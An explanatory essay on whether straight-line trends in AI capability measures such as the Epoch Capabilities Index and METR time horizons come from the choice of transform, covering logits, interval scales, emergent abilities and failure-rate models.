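# Whether straight lines on transformed AI capability scales are artifacts of the transform

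## Pass rates, ability scales and what a straight line is used to claim

Researchers track AI progress mainly with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks or questions that many models attempt under the same scoring rules. Each task or question is called an item, and a model's pass rate is the percentage of items it completes. To predict when models will reach an important level of capability, such as the level at which they become dangerous, forecasters often draw a line through the scores of the models released so far and extend it. Because pass rates cannot exceed 100%, forecasters usually convert them to another scale first, and on some of the best-known scales the line is nearly straight. Critics say the choice of scale may have made the line straight.

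### The ceiling at 100%

Suppose the best model of a year ago passed 50% of a benchmark's items and the best model of today passes 90%. A straight line through those two scores rises 40 percentage points a year and would reach an impossible 130% a year from now. In practice the benchmark saturates, meaning that scores flatten as they near 100% and good models and better ones get almost the same result. Scores also bunch together at the bottom, where, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, points out, a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. Models now improve so fast that they spend little time in the middle of any one benchmark's range, where scores distinguish them best. A flattening pass rate is therefore poor evidence that AI progress has slowed.

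A transform, which here means a strictly increasing function, removes the ceiling. It replaces each pass rate with a new number and always gives a higher pass rate a higher number, so it can change the distances between models but not their order. A common choice is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate and log is the natural logarithm. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds, the number of passes for each failure.

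| Pass rate | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/9 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.6 |

The logit has no upper or lower limit, so a straight-line forecast on this scale may still be wrong, but it never predicts a pass rate above 100%. The imaginary benchmark rose by 2.2 logits in a year. Another year at that pace would take it to 4.4, a pass rate of 98.8%, and a third would take it to 99.9%.

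The logit transform also changes the spacing between scores. The 9 points between 90% and 99% take up slightly more room on the logit scale than the 40 points between 50% and 90%. The last few items may be that much harder to answer correctly, but the scores alone don't establish this, because the spacing comes from the formula.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Converting pass rates to logits doesn't fix the shortage of information near the ceiling. If a model passes 99 items out of 100, one more failure lowers its logit by 0.7, about a third of the year's progress in the example. Forecasters who want a series spanning many years therefore need to join easy benchmarks to hard ones. An ability scale joins them by giving each model one number, inferred from its scores, and each item a difficulty on the same scale.

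The main example in what follows is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it, which treats a whole benchmark as a single item. Its core is one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The score is the predicted share of the benchmark that the model will pass. C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Each benchmark has its own slope parameter, α, which controls how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The link function, σ, converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Here it is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shape that rises from 0% to 100% and passes through 50% where capability equals difficulty.

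Ho and colleagues fixed their scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a capability of 1.60. Since e^(−1.60) is about 0.20, its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1/(1 + 0.20), or 83%. GPT-5, from August 2025, has a capability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 93%, only ten points higher. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65, GPT-5 should score 50%. GPT-4 should score 26% if the slope is 1, but only about 1.5% if the slope is 4.

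Overlap makes the joining possible. If one model was tested on an easy benchmark and another on a hard one, a third model tested on both connects them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together most closely reproduced those scores.

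A capability scale fitted with a logistic link function still uses the logit transform, because the logit is the inverse of the logistic curve. With a single benchmark of difficulty 0 and slope 1, a model's capability would be the logit of its pass rate. Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve for simplicity. They assumed that scores rise roughly in proportion to capability except where a benchmark is far too easy or far too hard, and they used an S-curve to smooth the transitions to those extremes.

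The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI fixed the scale of its published index, which has no maximum, by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Claims about rates, and about whether they rise or fall, require an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts. The scale's zero and unit can be arbitrary. Suppose three marathon runners finish at 12:10, 12:11 and 12:40. Their clock times form an interval scale, and the gaps between them would be the same if we counted from some time other than midnight. Their places (first, second and third) form an ordinal scale, on which only the order has meaning. The step from first to second looks the same as the step from second to third, though one is a minute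 and the other is 29 minutes.

Epoch AI presents the ECI as an interval scale. It says that, in theory, a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper slope indicates faster progress. It adds that other things people care about need not grow in proportion to ECI points. The claim that the steps are equal depends heavily on the link function σ, which determines how much capability a given rise in benchmark score represents.

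### Two pictures of the same progress

The other well-known scale comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its units are minutes and hours. METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025): the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not necessarily work for two hours itself; as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. (How METR estimates the horizon, and what critics make of it, is a matter for later.)

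Progress on the ECI looks steady. Epoch AI reports, from data of 1 September 2026, that the frontier has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A frontier model is one that sets a new best value on the scale when it is released. The table lists some frontier models with their ECI values and the value of Epoch's fitted line on each release date. The last column converts the ECI values into time horizons, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched.

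| Frontier model | Release | ECI | Fitted line | Horizon implied by the rule (GPT-5 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sept 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 | 0.16 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 5.6 |

The ECI column is close to a straight line when plotted against time, while the last column bends sharply upward even though it is only a transformation of the ECI column. Fourteen points a year is 2.8 doublings, or about one every four months.

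METR's own measurements bend in the same way. It estimates 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On an ordinary axis, the gap between the two models is larger than the distance from zero to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same space, the gap is about 1.3 doublings, an unremarkable step in a roughly straight series. The two models are 5 points apart on the ECI.

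METR warned in May 2026 that horizon values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on coverage of that update, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

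So two readers may agree on every test result and still disagree about how fast AI is improving. One who sees only the ECI chart may conclude that progress is steady, while one who sees only the time-horizon chart with an ordinary axis may conclude that it is accelerating sharply.

### What people claim from the lines

Some claims are only about which model is ahead. An ordinal scale is enough for these, because stretching or squeezing the scale cannot reverse a ranking. Too little data can still make the ranking doubtful. In the September data, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 (158.9 to 164.7), and the two intervals overlap almost completely.

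Claims about when a model will cross a threshold require much more. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 of their units a year and extended the line to about 4.4 units in October 2028, which they converted into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called the forecast naive and said that slower growth in computing power or AI's own contribution to research could bend the line. The predicted date also depends on the choice of scale. On the imaginary benchmark that went from 50% to 90% in a year, a straight line in pass rates and a straight line in logits both fit the two scores perfectly, but the first reaches 99% in under three months from now and the second takes thirteen.

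Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the tasks that AI can complete in real research work. He says that the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than they predict. If he is right, even a perfectly straight line could give the wrong date for reaching a threshold in real work, because progress on the benchmark doesn't match progress in that work.

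The most demanding claims are that progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, an index built from WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the question at one company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is that capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.

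The Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure as 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI, compared with Epoch's 14 since late 2024. The difference is weak evidence of a speed-up because the two figures use different versions of the index and cover different periods.

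A claim of this sort compares a gain low on the scale with a later gain higher up, and it fails if a point at the top represents less improvement than a point at the bottom. It also depends on the unit, since a time horizon that doubles every four months is accelerating in minutes but growing at a constant pace in doublings. Epoch AI measured in doublings by taking the logarithm of the time horizon to put progress "on an approximately linear scale", and then looked for departures from a line. This is a reasonable way to detect a change in the doubling time, but the rough straightness of the logged series was part of the reason for choosing the scale, so it can hardly count as a discovery.

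The ECI is a less obvious case. Ho and colleagues stress that their capability estimates rise linearly over time even though the fit used no information about release dates or computing power. But they chose σ, which sets the distances between models, and some transform can straighten any series that rises steadily, as the next section proves. The straightness could therefore be a fact about the models or a result of the chosen scale.

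## Why some transform always gives a straight line, and what follows

If a series of scores keeps rising, some transform will put it on a straight line. The proof takes two lines. Let p(t) be the best pass rate at time t, and suppose that it rises strictly and without jumps, so that each score belongs to exactly one date. Write p⁻¹(x) for the date on which models first reached the score x. Then, for any number a and any positive number b:

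g(x) = a + b·p⁻¹(x)

g(p(t)) = a + b·p⁻¹(p(t)) = a + b·t

Models reached higher scores on later dates, so g is strictly increasing and qualifies as a transform. It only replaces each score with the date on which models reached it, in units set by a and b. Plotting the transformed scores against time therefore plots dates against dates, which gives a straight line.

The same method produces any other rising shape. For any strictly increasing function h, the transform h(p⁻¹(x)) turns the series into h(t). A forecaster could use it to make the same record look exponential or appear to level off.

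Real data almost always meet the proof's condition, because a frontier series can only rise and, with a finite list of models, the forecaster can connect the points. But the proof covers only one rising series at a time. A model that scores below its predecessor stays below it on every transform, and two models with different scores and the same release date can't both lie on the line. A transform that straightens one benchmark's record may not straighten another's.

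### A perfect fit that predicts nothing

Suppose the best scores on a benchmark in five successive years are 5, 8, 30, 33 and 90%. The yearly gains are 3, 22, 3 and 57 points, which nobody would call steady. This transform straightens them anyway:

| Pass rate x (in %) | g(x) |
|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | 1 + (x − 5)/3 |
| 8 to 30 | 2 + (x − 8)/22 |
| 30 to 33 | 3 + (x − 30)/3 |
| 33 to 90 | 4 + (x − 33)/57 |

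The five scores become exactly 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The line's R², the share of the variation in the scores that it accounts for, is 1.

The line predicts a transformed score of 6 in the sixth year, but the table stops at 90%, so no pass rate has been assigned to 6 yet. If the next model scores 91%, the forecaster can continue the transform with 5 + (x − 90), which puts 91% at 6. If it scores 99%, the forecaster can use 5 + (x − 90)/9, which puts 99% at 6. In general, 5 + (x − 90)/(s − 90) puts any score s above 90% on the line. The perfect fit rules out only a score of 90% or less, and a model with such a score wouldn't be a frontier model.

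The logit fits the same five scores less well. The yearly gains are 0.5, 1.6, 0.1 and 2.9 logits, so the series is still visibly uneven. But its best-fitting line gives a definite forecast for the sixth year, about 93%, and the next model could prove it wrong. (The R² on the logit scale is 0.89, and even the raw pass rates manage 0.81. R² is generous to anything that rises, so a high value is weak evidence that a trend is straight.)

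### Counting the freedom

How much evidence a straight line provides depends on how the forecaster chose the transform. A line can always pass through two points, so the scores of n frontier models can depart from a line in n − 2 independent ways. A freely fitted transform assigns a value to each of the n scores. Two of those values only set the zero and the unit, and the remaining n − 2 are exactly enough to remove every departure.

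| How the forecaster got the transform | Departures left to test | With 5 models | With 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted it freely | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picked it from a short list after seeing the scores | n − 2, but with a higher chance of a lucky fit | 3 | 18 |
| Tuned one parameter | n − 3 | 2 | 17 |
| Fixed it in advance | n − 2 | 3 | 18 |

Picking a transform from a list involves no tuning, but the selection still creates some of the straightness. If each of five transforms has a 5% chance of straightening a record by luck, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 25%. It will usually be lower because the standard transforms resemble one another. For example, the probit is similar to the logit but uses the normal distribution in place of the logistic. Outsiders can't work out the real figure unless the forecaster lists the transforms that failed.

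Tuning a single parameter, such as an exponent that controls how far the transform stretches high scores, can typically remove one overall bend. This leaves nothing to test with three models, but a good deal with twenty. A straight line through twenty models would still be informative, though the absence of an overall bend would not be.

A straight line is a finding only if the transform was fixed in advance, because otherwise the choice of transform could have hidden departures from the line. A forecaster also chooses which data to include. Ho and colleagues used data from 2023 onwards in their main analysis because earlier data are sparse, and they acknowledge that this cutoff is an extra degree of freedom that risks overfitting. When the earlier models are included, the frontier rises by 0.42 of their units a year instead of 0.55.

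### The case that the scales are artifacts

The proof shows that straightness alone can't validate a scale. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, a position he calls "a counsel of despair".

His argument has two steps because a score is two steps removed from what people care about. A score on a maths test measures how well someone answers its questions, and answering those questions is only part of being good at maths. Both connections can be loose and still support a ranking. If one person scores 6 out of 10 and another scores 4, the first is probably better at maths. But it would be absurd to conclude that the first is 50% better, because that would require both connections to be almost exact.

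The relation between score and value can also vary by use. Lewis suggests that an autopilot may be worthless until it eliminates the last fraction of a percent of its errors, while an AI system that makes scientific breakthroughs may be transformative at any success rate. A gain from 98% to 99.9% would then provide nearly all of the autopilot's value but add little to the scientific system's. He compares benchmark scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror and refers readers to Lizka Vaintrob on this point. Benchmark designers can also distort scores unintentionally. If a third of a benchmark's tasks need the same skill, the first model to acquire it will gain up to 33 points, even if the skill is a small advance.

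Lewis likens the ECI to IQ. Psychologists who construct a classical IQ test map people's ranks onto a bell curve, so the curve determines the distances between scores. In the ECI, the link function σ determines those distances. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% equals one unit of capability, and a rise from 27% to 88% equals three.

A little algebra shows how much depends on this convention. In the model that Ho and colleagues fitted, the score depends on the difference C − D. Define new capabilities C′ = e^C and new difficulties D′ = e^D. The same model then reads

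score = 1/(1 + (D′/C′)^α)

and every predicted score is identical. GPT-4's capability goes from 1.60 to 5.0 and GPT-5's from 2.65 to 14.2, and their predicted scores on WinoGrande are still 83% and 93%. Yet a frontier that rose by 0.55 units a year now grows by 73% a year. Benchmark scores cannot show which version is right, since both fit them equally well. Whether capability grows linearly or exponentially here depends on whether we choose to express an advantage as a difference or as a ratio.

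Lewis doesn't think the exact shape of the link function matters much. He reports that models' ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks, so a chart of the ranks alone looks much like the published one. This suggests that the choice of σ matters little, but it also makes the sizes of the steps on the chart harder to interpret, because ranks contain no information about size. Rank also depends on release schedules. In Lewis's example, a company that released a hundred small upgrades before a much better model, instead of releasing only that model, would produce a burst of progress in rank, though the final model would be the same. He worries more about the benchmarks, because designers aim them at current models, which could straighten or bend the trend.

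He also grants that some scales are less arbitrary than others. AI capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power. But he thinks a useful interval scale has to match the real quantity almost exactly, not just beat an absurd alternative. That seems right for precise claims about acceleration, but it is too strict for rough ones. If one gain is ten times another on every scale that anyone has a reason to use, uncertainty about the right scale hardly matters.

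A reader of Lewis's post replied that temperature has the same difficulty. Thermometers based on an ideal gas and on electrical conductivity both seem linear, but their readings agree only at the two points where their makers calibrate them to match. Lewis has some hope that a theory might do for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature. AI capability has no such theory yet, and finding a straight line doesn't provide one.

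### The reply that the model was given no dates

Ho and colleagues can answer the charge that they built the straight line into their scale by pointing out that their fit used no dates. The transform g in the proof is built entirely from dates, so it was certain to give a straight line. Their fit instead adjusted 253 numbers (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, less two that fixed the zero and the unit) to reproduce benchmark scores. Because the fit had no data on time, it could not have adjusted those numbers to straighten a trend in time, and the line could have come out bent.

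The frontier series came out slightly bent. When Ho and colleagues searched it for a change of pace, the best break was in April 2024, with a slope of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the 2 they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. A transform tuned to straighten the record would have removed this kink, so the kink is good evidence that nobody tuned the transform that way. It also means that "linear" describes the result only roughly.

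The reply leaves open the choice of σ, which dates may have influenced somewhat. One reason Ho and colleagues give for an S-shaped link function is that benchmark scores generally follow a rough S-shape when plotted against computing power or time. A score follows a logistic curve in time exactly when its logit is a straight line in time. So although the fit used no dates, the shape of the curve reflects some knowledge of how scores had changed over time.

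The finding is still informative, because an S-shape on each benchmark separately doesn't guarantee a single line across all of them. If models had passed through each new, harder benchmark in half the time of the one before, the joined series would have curved upward. It stayed roughly straight because of how the models and benchmarks behaved together, given the logistic convention and the assumption that one link function suits every benchmark. But the exponential version of the scale fits the same 1,324 scores equally well without dates, so this argument can't establish that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of capability.

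### Which claims depend on the scale

A forecast of when models will cross a threshold doesn't need a scale with equal steps. Let C(t) be the frontier's value at time t and T the threshold. Any strictly increasing function h preserves order, so C(t) is below T exactly when h(C(t)) is below h(T). Relabeling both the scale and the threshold with h therefore leaves the crossing date unchanged.

If the frontier is at 162 on the ECI in June 2026 and rises 14 points a year, models cross a threshold of 176 in June 2027. Under Epoch AI's rule of thumb, 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so the threshold is 2.8 doublings away, at about seven times the June 2026 horizon. The horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, so models still cross in June 2027.

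The date changes if the forecaster converts the data and then draws a new straight line. By the same rule of thumb, the frontier's horizon in August 2025 was about a fifth of its June 2026 value. A straight line in hours through those two values reaches the threshold in a little over six years. The two forecasts differ because one assumes a constant number of doublings a year and the other assumes a constant number of hours a year, and relabelling the axis can't show which is right.

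A date forecast therefore needs a rule that describes past progress and will continue to hold. "The same number of points each year" is such a rule even if the points have no deeper meaning, so a badly distorted scale could give excellent dates if the rule holds on it. The piecewise transform doesn't meet this requirement because it gives no rule above 90%.

The forecaster must also choose the right threshold. Lewis has no objection in principle to extrapolating a measure to a set value, but he points out that only the choice of value then connects the forecast to what people care about. If nobody knows which ECI value makes a model dangerous, accurately predicting when models will reach 176 is of little use.

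Claims about rates do need equal steps, because the choice of h can arbitrarily change the ratio between an early gain and a later one. For example, the acceleration at the April 2024 break disappears under a permissible transform that stretches every distance below the frontier's value at that date by a factor of 1.95 and leaves the distances above it unchanged.

| Claim | Does it survive every relabelling? |
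|---|---|
| Model A is ahead of model B | Yes |
| One company reached a given score eight months after another | Yes |
| Models will cross the threshold in June 2027 | Yes, if the threshold and the rule of continuation are relabelled too |
| This year's gain was larger than last year's | No |
| Progress is twice as fast as before | No |
| Progress is linear, or exponential | No |

The lag between two companies doesn't change with the transform because it is the time between their reaching the same score. The last three claims require a reason to trust the scale's intervals that doesn't depend on the trend being straight.

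### The earlier dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers had a similar argument a few years earlier about sudden jumps instead of straight lines. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that are absent in smaller language models but present in larger ones, and so could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as models grow, over more than seven orders of magnitude, while scores on some tasks stay at chance level and then climb. On the tasks that *Emergence* (2025) reproduces from that paper, the climb begins at around 10²² training operations.

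Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the researcher's choice of metric creates the jump. Suppose a task requires a ten-digit answer, the metric gives credit only if every digit is right, and errors in different digits are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then the chance of getting a single digit right, raised to the tenth power.

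| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Steady progress on digits looks like no progress for a long time, followed by a surge. Small tests exaggerate the effect. With 100 questions, a model in the first row would almost always score zero, and one in the second row would score zero more than half the time. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same model outputs with metrics that give partial credit and found smooth, predictable improvement. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that larger models got more of the digits right on addition problems.

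Scoring each digit can separate two models that both score 0% on the original scale, because it uses more information about their answers. No transform of the original scores can do this, since any transform gives both models the same value. But digits aren't necessarily the right thing to count. Someone who needs a correct total has little use for a sum with seven of its ten digits right, so for that person the surge in correct totals is real.

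*Quanta* reported that some other scientists also thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a response by Du and colleagues, who plotted abilities against a model's prediction error during training instead of its size. They found that performance improves sharply once the error falls below a critical level, even on continuous metrics. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher error lack it and models with lower error have it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports a different explanation, that larger models simply get predictably better at using examples in a prompt and following instructions.

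If a quantity jumps from 20% to 60% without passing through the values between, no continuous, strictly increasing transform can close the gap. Later work therefore looked for breaks in continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found simultaneous breaks in several of them, including word length and vocabulary, and concluded that the models had really reorganised. A steep rise can still look like a jump if only a few points are sampled, though agreement between several measures makes that mistake less likely. Results from small models also may not carry over to large ones.

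*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. Researchers also study sudden transitions during a single model's training. Part of the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers how to detect these transitions, which network components to attribute them to, and why they happen.

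## Choosing a transform before looking at the trend

A forecaster can fix a transform in advance by announcing it before the next models appear. This prevents them from changing it to fit the new results, but it isn't a reason to expect a straight line on that scale. That reason has to come from something other than the trend, such as the make-up of the benchmark or the way models fail.

### Where a benchmark's S-curve comes from

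Suppose a model passes every item that is easier than its ability and fails every item that is harder. Its pass rate is then the share of items whose difficulty lies below its ability. Write C for the ability and F(C) for that share:

p = F(C), so C = F⁻¹(p)

The transform that recovers ability from the pass rate is F⁻¹. It depends only on how difficulty is spread across the items, which the benchmark's designers fixed when they chose the items.

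Two designers could each write a set of tasks that take a skilled person between 1 and 1,024 minutes, with longer tasks always harder. One might put the same number of tasks in each doubling of time, so that as many fall between 8 and 16 minutes as between 512 and 1,024. The other might spread the tasks evenly in minutes.

| Longest task solved | Pass rate, tasks even by doublings | Pass rate, tasks even in minutes |
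|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 30% | 0.7% |
| 16 minutes | 40% | 1.5% |
| 64 minutes | 60% | 6.2% |
| 256 minutes | 80% | 24.9% |
| 512 minutes | 90% | 50.0% |
| 1,024 minutes | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the same models are tested on three benchmarks, and the length of the longest task they can solve doubles every four months. Going from 8 to 16 minutes adds 10 points to the pass rate on the first benchmark and 0.8 on the second. Going from 512 to 1,024 minutes adds 10 points on the first and 50 on the second. The first benchmark's pass rate therefore rises in a straight line without a transform, while the second's roughly doubles every four months and needs a logarithm to straighten it. On the third benchmark, where most tasks take about half an hour and only a few are much shorter or longer, the pass rate follows an S-curve that flattens near the top because few hard tasks remain.

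Real models sometimes pass and sometimes fail the same item. But if this item-level uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the difficulties follow one with a standard deviation of 3, the benchmark's curve has a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2, so the designers' choice of difficulties still accounts for nearly all of its width. METR's tasks behave somewhat like the simple case, in which a model always passes or always fails a given item. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), the reanalysis found that when a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

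METR's suite resembles the one spread by doublings. Each doubling of the time horizon adds about 6 points to a model's raw score, as it would on a suite spread evenly over about 17 doublings, for example from one second to 36 hours. A METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, has said that the trend in horizons is exponential because the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and raw scores on them rise at a roughly constant rate. If each doubling adds 6 points and the raw score rises at a constant rate, the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

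This doesn't make the exponential trend an artifact. In the example, both designers would find that the length of the longest task solved doubled every four months, even though their raw scores look very different. The horizon's growth depends on the models and on how long people take to do the tasks. The straightness of the raw scores also depends on which task lengths the designers chose.

Human working times provide an independent reason for a transform, because METR can measure them without running any AI model. They are useful only if they track what AI models find difficult. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models passed it, and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, though elsewhere it rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. A model's advance from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one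 was therefore much easier than an advance from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. (Their difficulty scale relies on the logit too, so it isn't free of convention either.)

The same account explains the slope parameter in the ECI, which Ho and colleagues describe as controlling how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A steep slope means the tasks are similar in difficulty, so a small gain in ability lets a model solve many more of them. Their fit estimates the centre and width of each benchmark's spread, but they assume that the spread has the same shape for every benchmark.

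### The standard transforms

Each of the usual transforms corresponds to a particular distribution of difficulty. The fourth column of the table gives the size of the step from 90% to 99% relative to the step from 50% to 90%. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

| Transform | Formula | Shape | 90% to 99% | Spread of difficulty it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped linear | p, between a floor and a ceiling | Even steps that stop at both ends | 0.2 | Even over a limited range |
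| Complementary log-log | log(−log(1 − p)) | Stretches low scores more than high ones | 0.6 | A hump with a long tail of easy items |
| Probit | Φ⁻¹(p) | Stretches both ends equally | 0.8 | A normal bell curve |
| Logit | log(p/(1 − p)) | Stretches both ends equally, and more than the probit | 1.1 | A bell curve with more extreme items |
| Log-log | −log(−log p) | Stretches high scores more than low ones | 1.2 | A hump with a long tail of hard items |
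| Log failure rate | −log(1 − p) | Starts at 0 and has no upper limit | 1.4 | Mostly easy items, with ever fewer hard ones |

The choice of transform matters most near the ceiling. A model that goes from 90% to 99% has made about a fifth as much progress as one that goes from 50% to 90% if the clipped linear scale is right, but almost one and a half times as much if the log failure rate is right.

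Some of these transforms can also be justified without appealing to item difficulty. The log failure rate suits a process in which each year's work removes the same share of the remaining failures. On that scale, 90%, 99% and 99.9% are equally spaced. The complementary log-log suits a model that needs only one success among many independent attempts. If the attempts at an item produce one success on average, the chance of at least one is 63%. With twice as many attempts it is 86%, and with four times as many it is 98%. Each doubling of the attempts moves the model up this scale by the same amount.

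The clipped linear scale requires the weakest assumption. Ho and colleagues started with it, then smoothed its corners into a logistic curve. Strictly speaking, it is a transform only between its limits, because every model beyond the ceiling gets the same value.

A forecaster who doesn't want to commit to one formula can use an adjustable family. The Aranda-Ordaz family, named after the statistician who proposed it, has one parameter, λ:

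log(((1 − p)^(−λ) − 1)/λ)

The transform is the logit when λ = 1 and approaches the complementary log-log as λ approaches 0. Larger values of λ stretch the top of the scale further. At λ = 2, the step from 90% to 99% is 1.3 times the step from 50% to 90%. The forecaster could set λ from the known difficulties of the items, or from an older benchmark, and then keep it fixed.

All the formulas except the clipped linear one assume that scores run from 0% to 100%, but Ho and colleagues point out that this may be false. Random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. The usual correction rescales scores so that the floor becomes 0% and the ceiling becomes 100%. On the four-option test, a score of 40% becomes 20%, and its logit falls from −0.4 to −1.4. If faulty questions cap a benchmark at 95%, a score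 of 94% becomes 98.9%, and its logit rises from 2.8 to 4.5. That change is larger than most new models produce, so a forecaster needs to choose the floor, the ceiling and the formula in advance.

### A constant chance of failure at each step

A theory of how models fail can also select a transform. The simplest one extends the arithmetic of the ten-digit answers to a task of n steps, where mistakes are independent and the model gets each step right with probability q:

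success = qⁿ

A model that gets 99% of steps right completes only 37% of 100-step tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. Each model has a half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a model with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord found that this curve, with one adjustable number per model, fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. In METR's curve, the logit of the success rate falls by a fixed amount with each doubling of task length.

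Taking logarithms twice shows which transform the mechanism implies:

−log(−log p) = −log n − log(−log q)

Only the last term depends on the model, and when mistakes are rare, −log q is almost exactly the chance of a mistake at each step. So if developers halve that chance at regular intervals, pass rates on tasks of a given length will rise in a straight line on the log-log scale. Longer tasks lower the line but leave its slope unchanged. On the logit scale the same progress bends:

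| Task length as a multiple of the model's 50% horizon | Pass rate | Logit | Log-log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | −2.71 | −1.02 |
| 2 | 25% | −1.10 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 1/2 | 71% | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| 1/4 | 84% | 1.66 | 1.75 |
| 1/8 | 92% | 2.40 | 2.45 |

Each row halves the error rate. The log-log value rises by 0.69 each time, while the gains in logits shrink from 1.6 to 0.7. A forecaster using logits here would report a slowdown that never happened. But on a benchmark whose tasks vary in length, the average pass rate may not follow a straight line on either scale.

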